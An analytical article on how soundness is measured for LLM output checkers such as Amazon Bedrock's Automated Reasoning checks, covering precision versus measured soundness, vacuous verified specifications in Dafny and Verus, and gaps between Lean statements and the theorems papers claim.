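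The verdict depends on how the language model interpreted one phrase in the policy. Visitors may use credit for up to 50% of their "final admission", and the model's rule includes the $10 processing fee in that amount. The limit is therefore half of $38.125, or about $19, which allows $15 of credit. If the park doesn't count the processing fee, the limit is half of $28.125, or about $14. That is too little for credit to save any money, so the cheapest option is to pay $35.75 without credit, and the visitor can't get in. The chatbot's answer would then be right, and the solver would prove it valid just as rigorously. Logic can't determine which reading is correct, because that depends on what the park meant.

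### What a "valid" verdict covers

AWS says that the translation half of its system "may contain errors" because language models do it, but that the solver's half is "mathematically sound". AWS therefore promises a correct verdict only if the translation is correct.

A customer who reads only the technical reference for programmers could miss that condition. In AWS's *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningValidFinding*, a valid finding means the claims are "definitively true and logically implied by the premises". The user guide, AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, limits the guarantee to the parts of the text that the policy's variables capture. It gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim permission to submit homework late. A policy might have one variable for having a doctor's note, another for being allowed to submit late, and a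 rule that the first implies the second. If no variable records whether the note is genuine, the premise becomes "has a doctor's note", the conclusion follows, and the verdict may be "valid".

According to AWS, the system will probably list "fake doctor's note" as an untranslated premise and add a "no translations" finding, which customers should treat as a warning. However, "no translations" is missing from the published order for choosing the worst finding, which runs from "translation ambiguous" through "impossible", "invalid" and "satisfiable" to "valid". An application that uses only the overall verdict might therefore serve the answer. The checks return findings but never block anything, so the customer's software has to handle the findings.

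A teacher would call the homework verdict a false acceptance, but it is correct relative to the formal policy because the conclusion follows from the translated premise. Anyone who measures the checker's soundness has to choose between these standards when labeling test cases, and the resulting percentage depends on that choice.

*Position* (2026), a paper in favor of combining neural networks with symbolic checkers, argues that placing a sound solver or kernel after a translator keeps the final check sound, while a learned judge makes soundness probabilistic. It cites a prover that solved 95.08% of miniF2F, a set of competition problems, with Lean's kernel certifying every accepted step. But miniF2F's problems are already written in Lean, so the prover never has to translate a question. The argument is right about the formulas, but it doesn't extend to a refund policy, where users ask questions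 in English and a sound check of the wrong formula can still approve a wrong answer.

### Verified programs that promise too little

Verified software has the same weak point. A programmer writes a specification, a precise statement of what a program must do, and a verifier proves that the program meets it for every possible input. Language models now often write both the specification and the program. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to sort a list. If the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has no elements out of order.

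Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argue that the single word "verified" hides three properties:

- Acceptance: the verifier accepts the proof.
- Binding: the proof refers to the separate specification.
- Fidelity: the specification captures what the user asked for.

They tested the first two on programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny method can have an "ensures" clause, a statement about its output that the verifier must prove. The binding test requires at least one such clause to mention a function or condition defined in the specification file. The test takes less than ten milliseconds because it checks only names.

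A program can pass both tests and still be wrong. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and the specification defines a condition, *MaxCorrect*, that any output of zero or more satisfies. A method that guarantees *MaxCorrect* passes the binding test, but given the list 5, 3, 7, it can return 0 instead of 7 and still satisfy *MaxCorrect*.

For the first experiment, Vempaty and colleagues reproduced Li and colleagues' 2025 method, in which a language model writes Dafny code and a compiler translates it into Python. They used Claude Opus 4.7, which made ten attempts at each problem in three sets of programming exercises.

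| Problem set | Programs written | Accepted by Dafny | Accepted programs with any "ensures" clause | Accepted programs that refer to the specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1,640 | 1,625 (99.1%) | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 2,280 | 2,217 (97.2%) | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 10,550 | 9,731 (92.2%) | 10.9% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, then, only about 31 of the 1,625 accepted programs had a proof that referred to the specification. The examples in the prompt explain much of this, because they contained no postconditions, only test statements that Dafny assumes to be true while proving and checks when the program runs. The verifier still proved useful properties, such as termination, but most programs had no postcondition for it to prove.

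Most of these 1,640 programs worked anyway, with 1,519 passing HumanEval's ordinary tests and 1,270 passing a stricter set. At least 355 of the programs Dafny had accepted, over a fifth, must therefore have failed the stricter tests.

Vempaty and colleagues caution that a missing reference doesn't show that a proof is empty. A method that should double a number might have a postcondition stating directly that its output is twice its input. This postcondition is complete, but it fails the binding test because it names nothing in the specification file. A condition that is always true, however, passes if it has a name. The 1.9% is therefore a count of references and shouldn't be read as the share of meaningful proofs. The 94.7% of accepted HumanEval programs without any "ensures" clause are stronger evidence of empty proofs, since their methods guarantee nothing about their results.

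The second experiment examined fidelity. The team's own system, VCG, which rejects any component that fails the binding test, wrote programs in Dafny for conversion to Rust. The researchers ran the fully verified ones on hidden tests. Of 1,080 verified programs for the MBPP-Rust set, 124 (11.48%) failed. Of 1,545 for part of the VeriContest set, 229 (14.82%) failed. Weak specifications could have caused these failures, but so could errors in the conversion to Rust, the test software or the expected answers. The experiment didn't distinguish between these causes.

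These rates use accepted programs as the denominator. Dividing by all attempts, as in Amazon's definition of soundness, gives 5.96% for MBPP-Rust and 3.33% for VeriContest, which reverses the ranking. VeriContest looks better by this measure because VCG verified a smaller share of attempts there.

A program could pass the hidden tests and still have a poor specification. The researchers ran further checks on the 1,316 VeriContest programs that had passed the tests. One of these checks turns the specification into code and tests whether it rejects wrong outputs. Only 535 programs, or 40.7%, passed every check. The rest gave the right outputs on the tests, but their specifications might have allowed wrong programs to be proved correct too.

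*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result with Verus, a verifier for Rust. The study examined 13,716 files that five language models had generated for 762 tasks. It checked whether each specification was trivial, whether it gave the right verdict on sample inputs and outputs, and whether Verus could prove it equivalent to a reference specification. Only 42.3% of the files that Verus accepted got through all three checks unflagged. In one file, a method was supposed to return a shortest list from a collection. Its specification fixed the length of the result but didn't require it to come from the collection, so for the lists [1, 2] and [3] it allowed the answer [9].

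Some of the other 57.7% were correct. A failed attempt to prove two specifications equivalent doesn't show that they differ, and some of the references were faulty. Wang and colleagues selected 61 reference specifications for review and found probable defects in 36. After they repaired one of the 36, ten of the eleven files that had failed against it were equivalent to the repaired version.

One way to check a specification is to translate it back into English. In the tool that Amster and colleagues built, one language model describes the specification without seeing the original request, so that it doesn't just describe what it would expect to find. A second model then compares that description with the request. On a benchmark of 3,234 pairs, the tool was right more often overall than a single model that saw both the request and the specification. For statements in Lean, though, it approved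 11.6% of the incorrect ones, compared with 4.1% for a single model with the same hints, and its advantage came from rejecting fewer correct ones. A back-translation check is itself a learned checker with a false-acceptance rate, so adding one gives a second estimate of fidelity but doesn't prove it.

### What "checked in Lean" leaves open

Mathematicians face the same problem when an AI system produces a theorem together with a Lean proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard responded on his blog with four questions to ask about any such code, in Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

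1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

A computer can do most of the work of answering the last three questions. Compiling may need a large machine. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory on the 13 million lines that Anthropic had generated for Fermat's Last Theorem, and he succeeded only on a machine with 96 processor cores. For the third question, Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* looks for unproved placeholders and axioms beyond the standard ones. For the fourth, a user can recheck a proof with the additional kernels that now come with Lean (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026).

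Answering the first question requires someone who understands both the mathematics and the code. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. The statement looks right and Lean accepts it as well-formed, but it is false. Lean counts zero as a natural number, and the two sides are equal when a, b and c are all zero.

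Since the statement is false, no proof of it will compile. A mistake that makes a statement too strong tends to be caught this way, but one that makes it too weak can survive a successful proof. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a case from a benchmark called FaithformBench. A translation model received a deliberately wrong step, which said that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right value is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the premise is impossible and the false conclusion becomes provable. Amazon's system checks for contradictory premises before it returns "valid", but Lean accepts the theorem.

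This asymmetry limits what we can learn about a statement from a proof of it. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof is good evidence that the statement isn't accidentally false, but weaker evidence that it leaves nothing out.

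Buzzard estimates that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code never states the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. A reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily assume that the check covered the conjecture.

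Artificial Wasteland, a website written by AI, applied the four questions to the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. All six kernels it tried accepted every file, but its AI reviewers found thirteen statements on the pages that went beyond what the files proved, and left another twenty possible mismatches for later. The audit was small and the site was auditing itself, but the kernels could not have found any of those errors because they don't check the text of the pages.

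In the official Lean Language Reference, *Validating a Lean Proof* also distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and states that Lean can check only the first. It also advises users to treat AI-generated proofs that no one has reviewed as if they might be malicious.

### How often formal statements miss their meaning

Researchers have begun to measure how often the answer to Buzzard's first question is no. *Paper2Lean* (2026) presents a system that translates whole research papers into Lean. Four experts compared its output with 20 papers and judged 473 of 494 statements faithful, or 95.7%. Lean had accepted the code for the other 21 too, with no gaps in the proofs. A faithful statement had to keep the meaning and scope of the original. It could add an assumption that the paper had left unstated, but it could not assume a key fact that the paper had proved.

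Expert review also misses errors. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people wrote 50 statements in Lean and reviewed them. Language models then found real mistakes in 11 of the reviewed statements. In another seven cases, the original paper had omitted an assumption that its theorem needed to be true. If reviewers can overlook errors in 22% of statements, the 95.7% for Paper2Lean may be too high, although the two projects covered different mathematics and may have applied different standards. FormalConjectures, a collection of 3,604 statements, had received 511 corrections of this kind by October 2026.

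These rates can't be multiplied into the kernel's guarantee to give each theorem a degree of soundness, because a proof either concerns the intended claim or it doesn't. A reader can often find out which. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes a tool in which ordinary programs trace whether Lean has fully proved a result, while a language model separately judges whether the Lean statement matches the paper. A mistake by the model can mislabel a statement's faithfulness, but it can't make an unproved result appear proved.

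Keeping the proved and measured parts apart also shows reviewers what they need to read. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which Lean's kernel checked. The result depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the processor behaves. A reviewer can rely on the kernel to check the proofs but needs to read these 26,000 lines, because a mistake in them could mean that the proofs establish something other than Signal's security.

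## Recomputing the percentage from the counts

Amazon's 99.4% figure is for the whole checker, including translation, tested on answers whose correct verdicts were known. Bayless and colleagues publish the four counts behind the figure, so readers can recompute it and calculate other measures from the same test.

### The counts behind 99.4%

The test has 563 answers to questions about policy documents, of which 377 are right and 186 are wrong. Language models can respond differently each time, so the researchers ran the whole checker three times on every answer, for a total of 1,689 decisions. At the strictest setting, which requires all three translations of an answer to agree, the results were:

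| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 169 | 962 | 1,131 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 548 | 558 |
| Total | 179 | 1,510 | 1,689 |

The paper defines measured soundness as

1 − (false acceptances / all decisions).

Ten false acceptances in 1,689 decisions is 0.6%, which leaves 99.4%. Four other common rates use the same counts but answer different questions.

| Rate | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
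|---|---|---|---|
| Measured soundness | 1 − 10/1,689 | 99.4% | How likely is a request to end without a wrong approval? |
| False-acceptance rate | 10/558 | 1.8% | If an answer is wrong, how likely is the checker to accept it? |
| Precision | 169/179 | 94.4% | If the checker accepts an answer, how likely is the answer to be right? |
| Recall | 169/1,131 | 14.9% | If an answer is right, how likely is the checker to accept it? |
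| Accuracy | (169 + 548)/1,689 | 42.45% (printed as 42.4%) | How often does the checker give the correct verdict? |

Suppose a chatbot handles 1,000 requests like those in the test. The checker would approve about 106 answers, 6 of them wrong, and reject the other 894, about 570 of them right. The wrongly approved answers would be 0.6% of all answers but 5.6% of approved ones, or about one in 18.

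The share of requests that end in a wrong approval equals the share of answers that the checker accepts (10.6%) times the share of those acceptances that are wrong (5.6%). A developer can therefore raise measured soundness either by making the checker's acceptances more reliable or by having it accept fewer answers.

Published counts also let readers catch mistakes. For a smaller test on Ryanair's refund policy, the paper reports a false-acceptance rate of 8.7% for the version that no person had edited. The same row lists 2 false acceptances and 16 correct rejections, which gives a rate of 2 out of 18, or 11.1%.

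### Checkers that ignore the answers

A checker can raise its score by accepting fewer answers, so it helps to know what it could score without reading them. Here are the results for three checkers that don't read the answers, and for Amazon's, on the same 1,689 decisions. The random checker's figures are averages.

| Checker | Measured soundness | False-acceptance rate | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
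|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 100% | 0% | undefined | 0% | 33% |
| Accepts everything | 67% | 100% | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| Accepts 3% of answers at random | 99% | 3% | 67% | 3% | 34% |
| Amazon's, strictest setting | 99.4% | 1.8% | 94.4% | 14.9% | 42% |

A checker that rejected every answer would score higher than Amazon's on measured soundness. Amazon's checker is also less accurate than one that accepted every answer would be. No checker can score below 67% for soundness on this test, because only a third of the decisions concern wrong answers. A test with a different share of wrong answers would have a different minimum. The random checker would accept about 51 answers, about 17 of them wrong, and still reach Amazon's 99% target.

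Still, Amazon's checker clearly does better than chance. If it had picked its 179 acceptances at random, about 59 would have been wrong instead of 10. Its measured soundness would then have been 96.5%, which is a fairer baseline for the 99.4% than zero. The difference is easier to see in precision, which would have been 67% instead of 94.4%.

A real system has behaved like the checker that rejects everything. Raza and Milic-Frayling tested their system with GPT-3.5, an older and weaker language model, on 230 questions from law school admission tests and 300 puzzles about putting objects in order. It verified no answers in either set. They printed a dash for its precision because there were no verified answers to divide by, whereas Amazon's formula would have given it 100% on both sets.

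### Other checkers on the same test

Bayless and colleagues ran more than a dozen alternatives on the same answers. LINC, Logic-LM and Proof of Thought translate text into formulas for a solver, as Amazon's checker does. LINC repeats each translation several times with one model and takes a majority vote over the solver's results. The judge panel prompts a language model for a direct verdict three times and accepts an answer only if all three are approvals. SelfCheckGPT looks for inconsistencies between several sampled responses, and the FACTS judge uses a prompt from FACTS Grounding, a benchmark for factual accuracy.

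| Checker | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Measured soundness | Precision | Recall | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 99.9% | 98.7% | 6.6% | 696 |
| Amazon, 3 of 3 translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% | 5 |
| Amazon, 2 of 3 agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2% | 93.2% | 16.9% | 9 |
| Amazon, single translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% | 1 |
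| Judge panel, 3 of 3 approve | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% | – |
| Logic-LM | 210 | 33 | 98.0% | 86.4% | 18.6% | 1,149 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 976 | 118 | 93.0% | 89.2% | 86.3% | – |
| Proof of Thought | 817 | 189 | 88.8% | 81.2% | 72.2% | 0 |
| FACTS judge, whole response | 991 | 274 | 83.8% | 78.3% | 87.6% | – |

The FACTS judge accepted 274 of the 558 wrong answers, or 49%, which readers would be unlikely to guess from its measured soundness of 83.8%.

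LINC has the highest measured soundness, but it accepted only 76 answers. The paper requires at least 99% soundness and then prefers the checker with higher recall, which puts Amazon's checker ahead of LINC. This ranking depends heavily on the threshold. With a 98% threshold, the judge panel would rank first, with more than twice the recall of Amazon's strictest setting.

Measured soundness can also be higher for a checker with both lower precision and lower recall. Amazon's single-translation version scores 98.4% and the judge panel scores 98.2%, even though the panel accepted more right answers and a slightly smaller share of its acceptances were wrong (7.6% against 7.8%). The single-translation version scores higher only because it accepted fewer answers. The gap is small and another run might reverse it, but a larger gap could arise the same way.

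The errors in the last column are cases where a system couldn't formalize the text and so gave no verdict. The four counts in each row still add up to 1,689, so the table must treat errors as rejections. Excluding LINC's 696 errors leaves one false acceptance in 993 verdicts, so its measured soundness is still 99.9%. But Logic-LM gave only 540 verdicts, 33 of them false acceptances, and its measured soundness drops from 98.0% to 93.9% when errors are excluded.

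Researchers disagree about what to do with such cases. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of programs that grade models' mathematical answers during training, computes error rates only over the verdicts that a program returned, and prints "N/A" instead of zero where there were none. In *FoVer*, which presents another model-plus-solver checker, Pei, Du and Jin count a translation that fails to run as a wrong answer. When they tested Logic-LM with GPT-4o on a set of logic problems, its translations ran in 50.5% of cases and gave the right result in 73.3% of those, so they score it at 37.0%.

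For a guardrail, treating an error as a rejection is reasonable, since the customer doesn't receive an approved answer in either case. But comparing Amazon's 5 errors with LINC's 696 may make Amazon's checker look better than it is. The checker returns "translation ambiguous" or "no translations" for text it can't formalize reliably, so some cases that would count as errors for LINC may count as ordinary rejections for Amazon.

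### Why Amazon counts this way

Bayless and colleagues give two reasons for their choice. The main one is that their customers, companies whose chatbots handle thousands of conversations a day, want to know how likely any given request is to be wrongly approved. Precision instead measures how likely an approval is to be correct once the checker has given it. The paper describes soundness as an estimate of a prior probability and precision as an estimate of a posterior one.

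The authors also argue that rejection is safe in regulated work. Wrongly approving an answer, such as one telling a customer that they qualify for a loan at 0% interest, does harm at scale. After a rejection, the chatbot can revise its answer using the checker's feedback, or a person can take over, so low recall leads to more deferrals rather than more failures.

They acknowledge that their measure, like any notion of soundness, "rewards abstention and is incomplete on its own", so they report recall beside it.

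The first reason is a good one for an operator, who needs the number of wrong approvals per thousand requests to budget for complaints and compensation. That number can't be calculated from precision alone. A checker with 94.4% precision would produce about 6 wrong approvals per thousand requests if it accepted 11% of answers, but 56 if it accepted all of them. But a customer service agent who sees "valid" on the screen needs the probability that this answer is right, which was 94.4% in the test.

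The argument that rejections are safe depends on what happens to the rejected answers. Amazon's checker rejected 85% of the right answers, and 64% of the answers it rejected were right. If staff review the rejected answers and find that most are right, they might start approving them without checking carefully. The checker also saves less work than the 99.4% might suggest, because it approved only 179 of 1,689 answers and left nearly 90% for someone or something else to handle.

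Reporting recall exposes the trivial checkers, since the one that rejects everything has a recall of 0% and the random one has 3%. But to calculate precision from soundness and recall, a reader also needs the share of test answers that were right, which the paper also reports. Its abstract, where many readers will stop, gives the soundness and a "near-zero false positive rate" but leaves out recall.

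### Three ways to turn soundness into a percentage

A checker is logically sound if every item it accepts is correct, so a single false acceptance makes it unsound. To express partial success as a percentage, one must first choose which items to count.

- Over all items, the rule fails only for the false acceptances, so it holds for 1,679 of Amazon's 1,689 decisions, or 99.4%. This is measured soundness. Every rejection counts as a success, because a rejected item can't break a rule about accepted ones.
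- Over accepted items, the rule holds for 169 of 179, or 94.4%. This is precision.
- Over wrong items, the rule amounts to "the checker rejects it", which holds for 548 of 558, or 98.2%. This is one minus the false-acceptance rate.

If a checker makes no false acceptances, all three are 100%, except that precision is undefined if it accepts nothing. Logicians therefore never had to choose between them. Once the checker makes a false acceptance, the three can differ, and each is a defensible way to grade soundness.

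Amazon treats the rule like any "if ... then" sentence in classical logic, which is true whenever its first half is false. Logicians call such cases vacuously true. Amazon's checker doesn't count them as support when it compares translations, but measured soundness includes them. Of the 1,679 decisions that count as successes, 1,510 are rejections.

Su and colleagues make the same choice for their instruction checker. Its 23 false acceptances in 820 cases correspond to a measured soundness of 97.2%, which would miss Amazon's target. Yet its precision is 94.2%, almost the same as Amazon's 94.4%. It scores lower on soundness mainly because it accepted 48% of the texts it checked, including 95.4% of the correct ones. The two tests cover different tasks, so they don't show which checker is better, but they do show that a two-point gap in measured soundness can arise solely because one checker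 accepts fewer texts.

The choice of denominator matters more for the simple judge in the same study. GPT-4.1, judging alone, approved 347 of the 429 bad texts, or 81%, compared with 5.4% for the full checker. Its published false-positive rate was 42.3% because the 347 approvals were divided by all 820 texts, and a reader could take that rate to mean that it caught more than half of the bad ones.

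Raza and Milic-Frayling instead report precision together with coverage, the share of answers that their system verified. With GPT-4, a stronger model, the system verified 50 of the 230 law school questions (21.7%). Of those 50 answers, 47 matched the dataset's original answer key, which gives a precision of 94.0%. The researchers found mistakes in the key, and correcting them raised the precision to 100%. On the original key, Amazon's formula would give 98.7% for the same three disagreements.

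In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) train language models to write formulas, run them through a solver and decide when to stop. Their "soundness" is close to precision. It is the share of right answers among the attempts that a model chose to finish, while completeness is the share of right answers that came from such attempts. An attempt counts as finished when the model submits an answer before running out of turns, whether or not the solver has proved anything. Soundness therefore measures how well a model judges that it is done. Completeness was at least 99.9% in every configuration they report, because the models nearly always finished when they had a right answer.

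Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, apply the word "soundness" to explanations. Their system turns formal proof records into English for compliance officers. A second network tries to rebuild each record from the English, and a program compares the two. Rodriguez et al. call soundness a hard constraint, since a single invented fact could mislead a reader, and report that 90.0% of 420 explanations met it. This rate describes the explanations themselves, not a checker's decisions about them, because the system has no accept-or-reject step.

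Even "false-accept rate" has more than one meaning. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) has a language model write small programs that check proposed counterexamples to mathematical statements. One of its authors reviewed 177 decisions and found that 2 of the 101 accepted examples were invalid. The paper calls this a false-accept rate of 2.0%, which is one minus precision. The same two errors are 2.6% of the 76 invalid examples in the sample and 1.1% of all decisions.

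| Paper | Name of the rate | What it is divided by | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayless and colleagues | Soundness | All decisions | 99.4% |
| Su and colleagues | False positives, as a measure of soundness | All cases | 2.80% |
| Raza and Milic-Frayling | Precision | Verified answers | 94.0%, or 100% with a corrected key |
| Ganguly and colleagues | Soundness | Attempts the model chose to finish | Differences between models |
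| Rodriguez and colleagues | Soundness | All explanations | 90.0% |
| *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* | False-accept rate | Accepted examples | 2.0% |

### Whether the word misleads

Bayless and colleagues present their measure as "inspired by" soundness in logic, define it twice and report every count. They don't claim that the checker as a whole is logically sound. Some researchers still think a percentage like this is the wrong kind of assurance.

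*Position* makes that argument for problems with hard constraints, such as Sudoku, scheduling and compliance checking. Accuracy describes a set of cases, while each individual output is either certified or not. Even if a system is 99.9% accurate, its user can't tell whether a given output is one of the exceptions. Accuracy can also collapse when the cases change. SATNet, a neural network that solves Sudoku, got 98.3% of puzzles right when they came with 31 to 42 digits filled in, like those it had trained on. On puzzles with 17 to 34 digits filled in, it got 3.2% right.

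Checking a finished Sudoku grid is far easier than solving one, so the paper proposes that a program check every grid and hand the failures to a conventional solver. AKOrN, a stronger neural network, solves 89.5% of the harder puzzles. With the check and the fallback, the system never returns an invalid grid, however bad the network is. The paper calls a system certified only if every output that reaches the user has passed a symbolic check. The paper argues that a learned judge can't provide that check because soundness then "becomes probabilistic", and even strong judges accept too many wrong outputs to meet the paper's own limit of 1%.

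When the input is English, soundness is probabilistic for the solver-based checkers in the Amazon results too, so a percentage suits them as well as it suits a judge. LINC, Logic-LM, Proof of Thought and Amazon's checker all use a solver, and their measured soundness ranges from 88.8% to 99.9%. Proof of Thought accepted 189 wrong answers, while the judge panel, which has no solver, accepted 30. All ten of the wrong answers that Amazon's strictest setting accepted had passed the solver's check.

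*Position* does recognize this kind of failure. It lists "formulation errors", in which a model mistranslates a problem for the solver, among the weaknesses of language models that use tools. It also restricts its thesis to constraints that people can specify. A compliance rule meets that condition only after someone has formalized it correctly, and making the solver's check mandatory doesn't ensure that. So the paper is right that a rate can't certify an individual answer, but its remedy wouldn't have stopped Amazon's ten false acceptances. For the checker as a whole, no one could have reported more than a rate.

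Papers differ on what to call the rate. Raza and Milic-Frayling, whose checker also translates English for a solver, say that no such method can give formal guarantees, and they settled on "near-certain". *Trust but Verify* (2026), which uses one language model to question another, does not claim formal soundness and tests only whether accepted answers are right more often than rejected ones. That difference collapsed on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) qualifies "soundness" with "probabilistic" and gives each step of an argument a score between 0 and 1. Balcan and colleagues count "soundness mistakes" but call a verifier sound only if it never makes one.

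Engineers who verify neural networks still use "soundness" in its absolute sense. Their tools try to prove that a network never misbehaves within a given range of inputs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a set of problems called SoundnessBench, in which every claim the tools are asked to prove is false and some of the counterexamples are deliberately hard to find. If a tool reports a proof of one of these claims, the organizers conclude that the tool probably has a bug. An engineer from that field might reasonably read "99.4% soundness" as an admission of a defect, while a bank's compliance officer might read it as nearly a proof. AWS adds to the confusion by also using the word in its absolute sense, for the solver's half of the same product.

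Readers are most likely to misread the 99.4% as the chance that an approved answer is right, and the paper comes close to making the same mistake. Its introduction says that a good guardrail ensures that "when it reports an answer as valid, it actually is". That describes approved answers, so the matching figure is precision, the share of "valid" verdicts that were right, which was 94.4% in this test. Later, the authors instead cite the 99.4% as grounds for trusting "valid" verdicts enough to cut back on review.

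In the abstract of the November 2025 version, Bayless and colleagues similarly inferred a near-zero false-positive rate from soundness above 99%. On this test, 99% soundness is compatible with accepting 16 of the 558 wrong answers, or 2.9%, and on a test with fewer wrong answers the rate could be much higher. The later version reports soundness and the false-positive rate separately. The statement "The checker wrongly approves 0.6% of requests" would give operators the number they asked for, and they would be unlikely to mistake it for the reliability of an approval.

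## Comparing the test cases with the cases in use

The 0.6% rate of wrong approvals comes from a test in which a third of the answers were wrong. A company whose chatbot is wrong more or less often, or makes different kinds of mistakes, will get a different percentage from the same checker.

### How the share of wrong answers changes the score

For a request to end in a wrong approval, the answer must be wrong and the checker must accept it. If w is the share of wrong items and f is the false-acceptance rate, this happens in a share w × f of all requests. Therefore

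measured soundness = 1 − w × f.

Precision also depends on recall, r. Right answers that the checker accepts make up a share (1 − w) × r of all requests, so

precision = (1 − w) × r / ((1 − w) × r + w × f).

In Amazon's test, w was 33%, f was 1.8% and r was 14.9%. The table below holds f and r at those values and varies w.

| Share of wrong answers | Right answers accepted, per 1,000 requests | Wrong answers accepted, per 1,000 requests | Measured soundness | Precision |
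|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 142 | 0.9 | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| 33% | 100 | 5.9 | 99.4% | 94.4% |
| 90% | 15 | 16 | 98.4% | 48% |

Soundness falls by only 1.5 points between the first row and the last, while precision falls by more than half. In the last row, an approved answer is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, yet the vendor could report soundness above 98%, because with f at 1.8%, soundness can't drop below 98.2% even if every answer is wrong. The checker would meet Amazon's 99% target even with up to about 56% of the answers wrong.

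Error rates in practice can be very high or very low. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), experts graded language models' solutions to recent math competition problems. Of the 72 solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, 4 were entirely correct, so 94% were wrong. *HalluPeer* (2026), a study of hallucinations in scientific peer reviews, found 20 genuine ones in 1,161 reviews, or about 1.7%.

Precision for a different chatbot can be calculated from the odds that its answers are right before the check. An acceptance multiplies those odds by r/f, which is about 8.3 for Amazon's strictest setting. In the test, the odds were about 2 to 1 before the check and 17 to 1 after an acceptance. If a chatbot gives nine wrong answers for every right one, the odds after an acceptance are 8.3 to 9, or slightly worse than even.

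As long as f and r stay fixed, w doesn't affect how two checkers rank on the same answers. The checker with the lower f always has the higher soundness, and the one with the higher r/f always has the higher precision. But if two vendors tested their checkers on different answers, the vendor whose test had fewer wrong answers has an advantage unrelated to its checker.

Even a checker that accepts everything can score high on soundness. Its f is 100%, so its soundness is 1 − w. It scored 67% on Amazon's test, but if only 0.5% of a chatbot's answers were wrong, it would score 99.5%, which is higher than Amazon's published figure. Amazon's own checker would then score 99.99%. These similar scores correspond to 5 and about 0.09 wrong approvals per thousand requests, respectively. A buyer can see what a checker contributes by comparing its soundness with 1 − w, the score for using no checker.

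### Where Amazon's wrong answers came from

The one-third share of wrong answers in Amazon's test comes from how the researchers built the test, not from any chatbot's record. Bayless and colleagues started with ConditionalQA, a set of questions about long documents, where many answers hold only under stated conditions. They used 391 questions about 59 documents. Human annotators had answered 377 of the questions and marked the other 14 as unanswerable from the text. The researchers then altered some of the right answers to make 172 wrong ones, and called the enlarged set ConditionalQA-logic.

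Suppose an annotator's answer was "Yes, you can claim the grant if you live alone" (an invented example). The alterations would work roughly as follows:

| Kind of item | Number | How the researchers obtained it | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 377 | Kept the original answer and its conditions | "Yes, if you live alone" |
| Invalid | 112 | Reversed the answer but kept the conditions | "No, if you live alone" |
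| Satisfiable | 56 | Removed the conditions | "Yes" |
| Impossible | 4 | Merged contradictory answers and their conditions | "Yes and no, if you live alone and don't live alone" |
| No translations | 14 | Kept the questions that annotators had marked unanswerable | An answer about a grant that the document never mentions |

Researchers have good reasons to insert errors deliberately. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), which also inserts errors to build its test, explains that natural ones are infrequent and unpredictable, vary between models and cost a lot to label. Testers already know where an inserted error is.

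But a chatbot might never make the mistakes in the altered examples, or might make others far more often. Bayless and colleagues list this as a limitation, warning that the examples "may not fully capture the kinds of errors real LLMs produce in practice", and leave a test on natural errors to future work. The right answers didn't come from a chatbot either, so recall in use could also differ from 14.9%. For example, a chatbot's answer may contain several claims, any of which can lead to a rejection.

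Another difference, which may favor customers, is that they can have experts review their rules, whereas Amazon ran the test with rules that no person had corrected. In the smaller test on Ryanair's refund policy, such a review eliminated the two false acceptances and raised recall from 25% to 45.5%. However, the reviewers kept only about a third of the test cases out of the correction process, so the improvement on new questions may be smaller.

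### A change in the kinds of error

The formulas above adjust for a different share of wrong answers but hold f fixed. In fact f may change too, because it is an average over different kinds of error, some of which are easier to catch than others.

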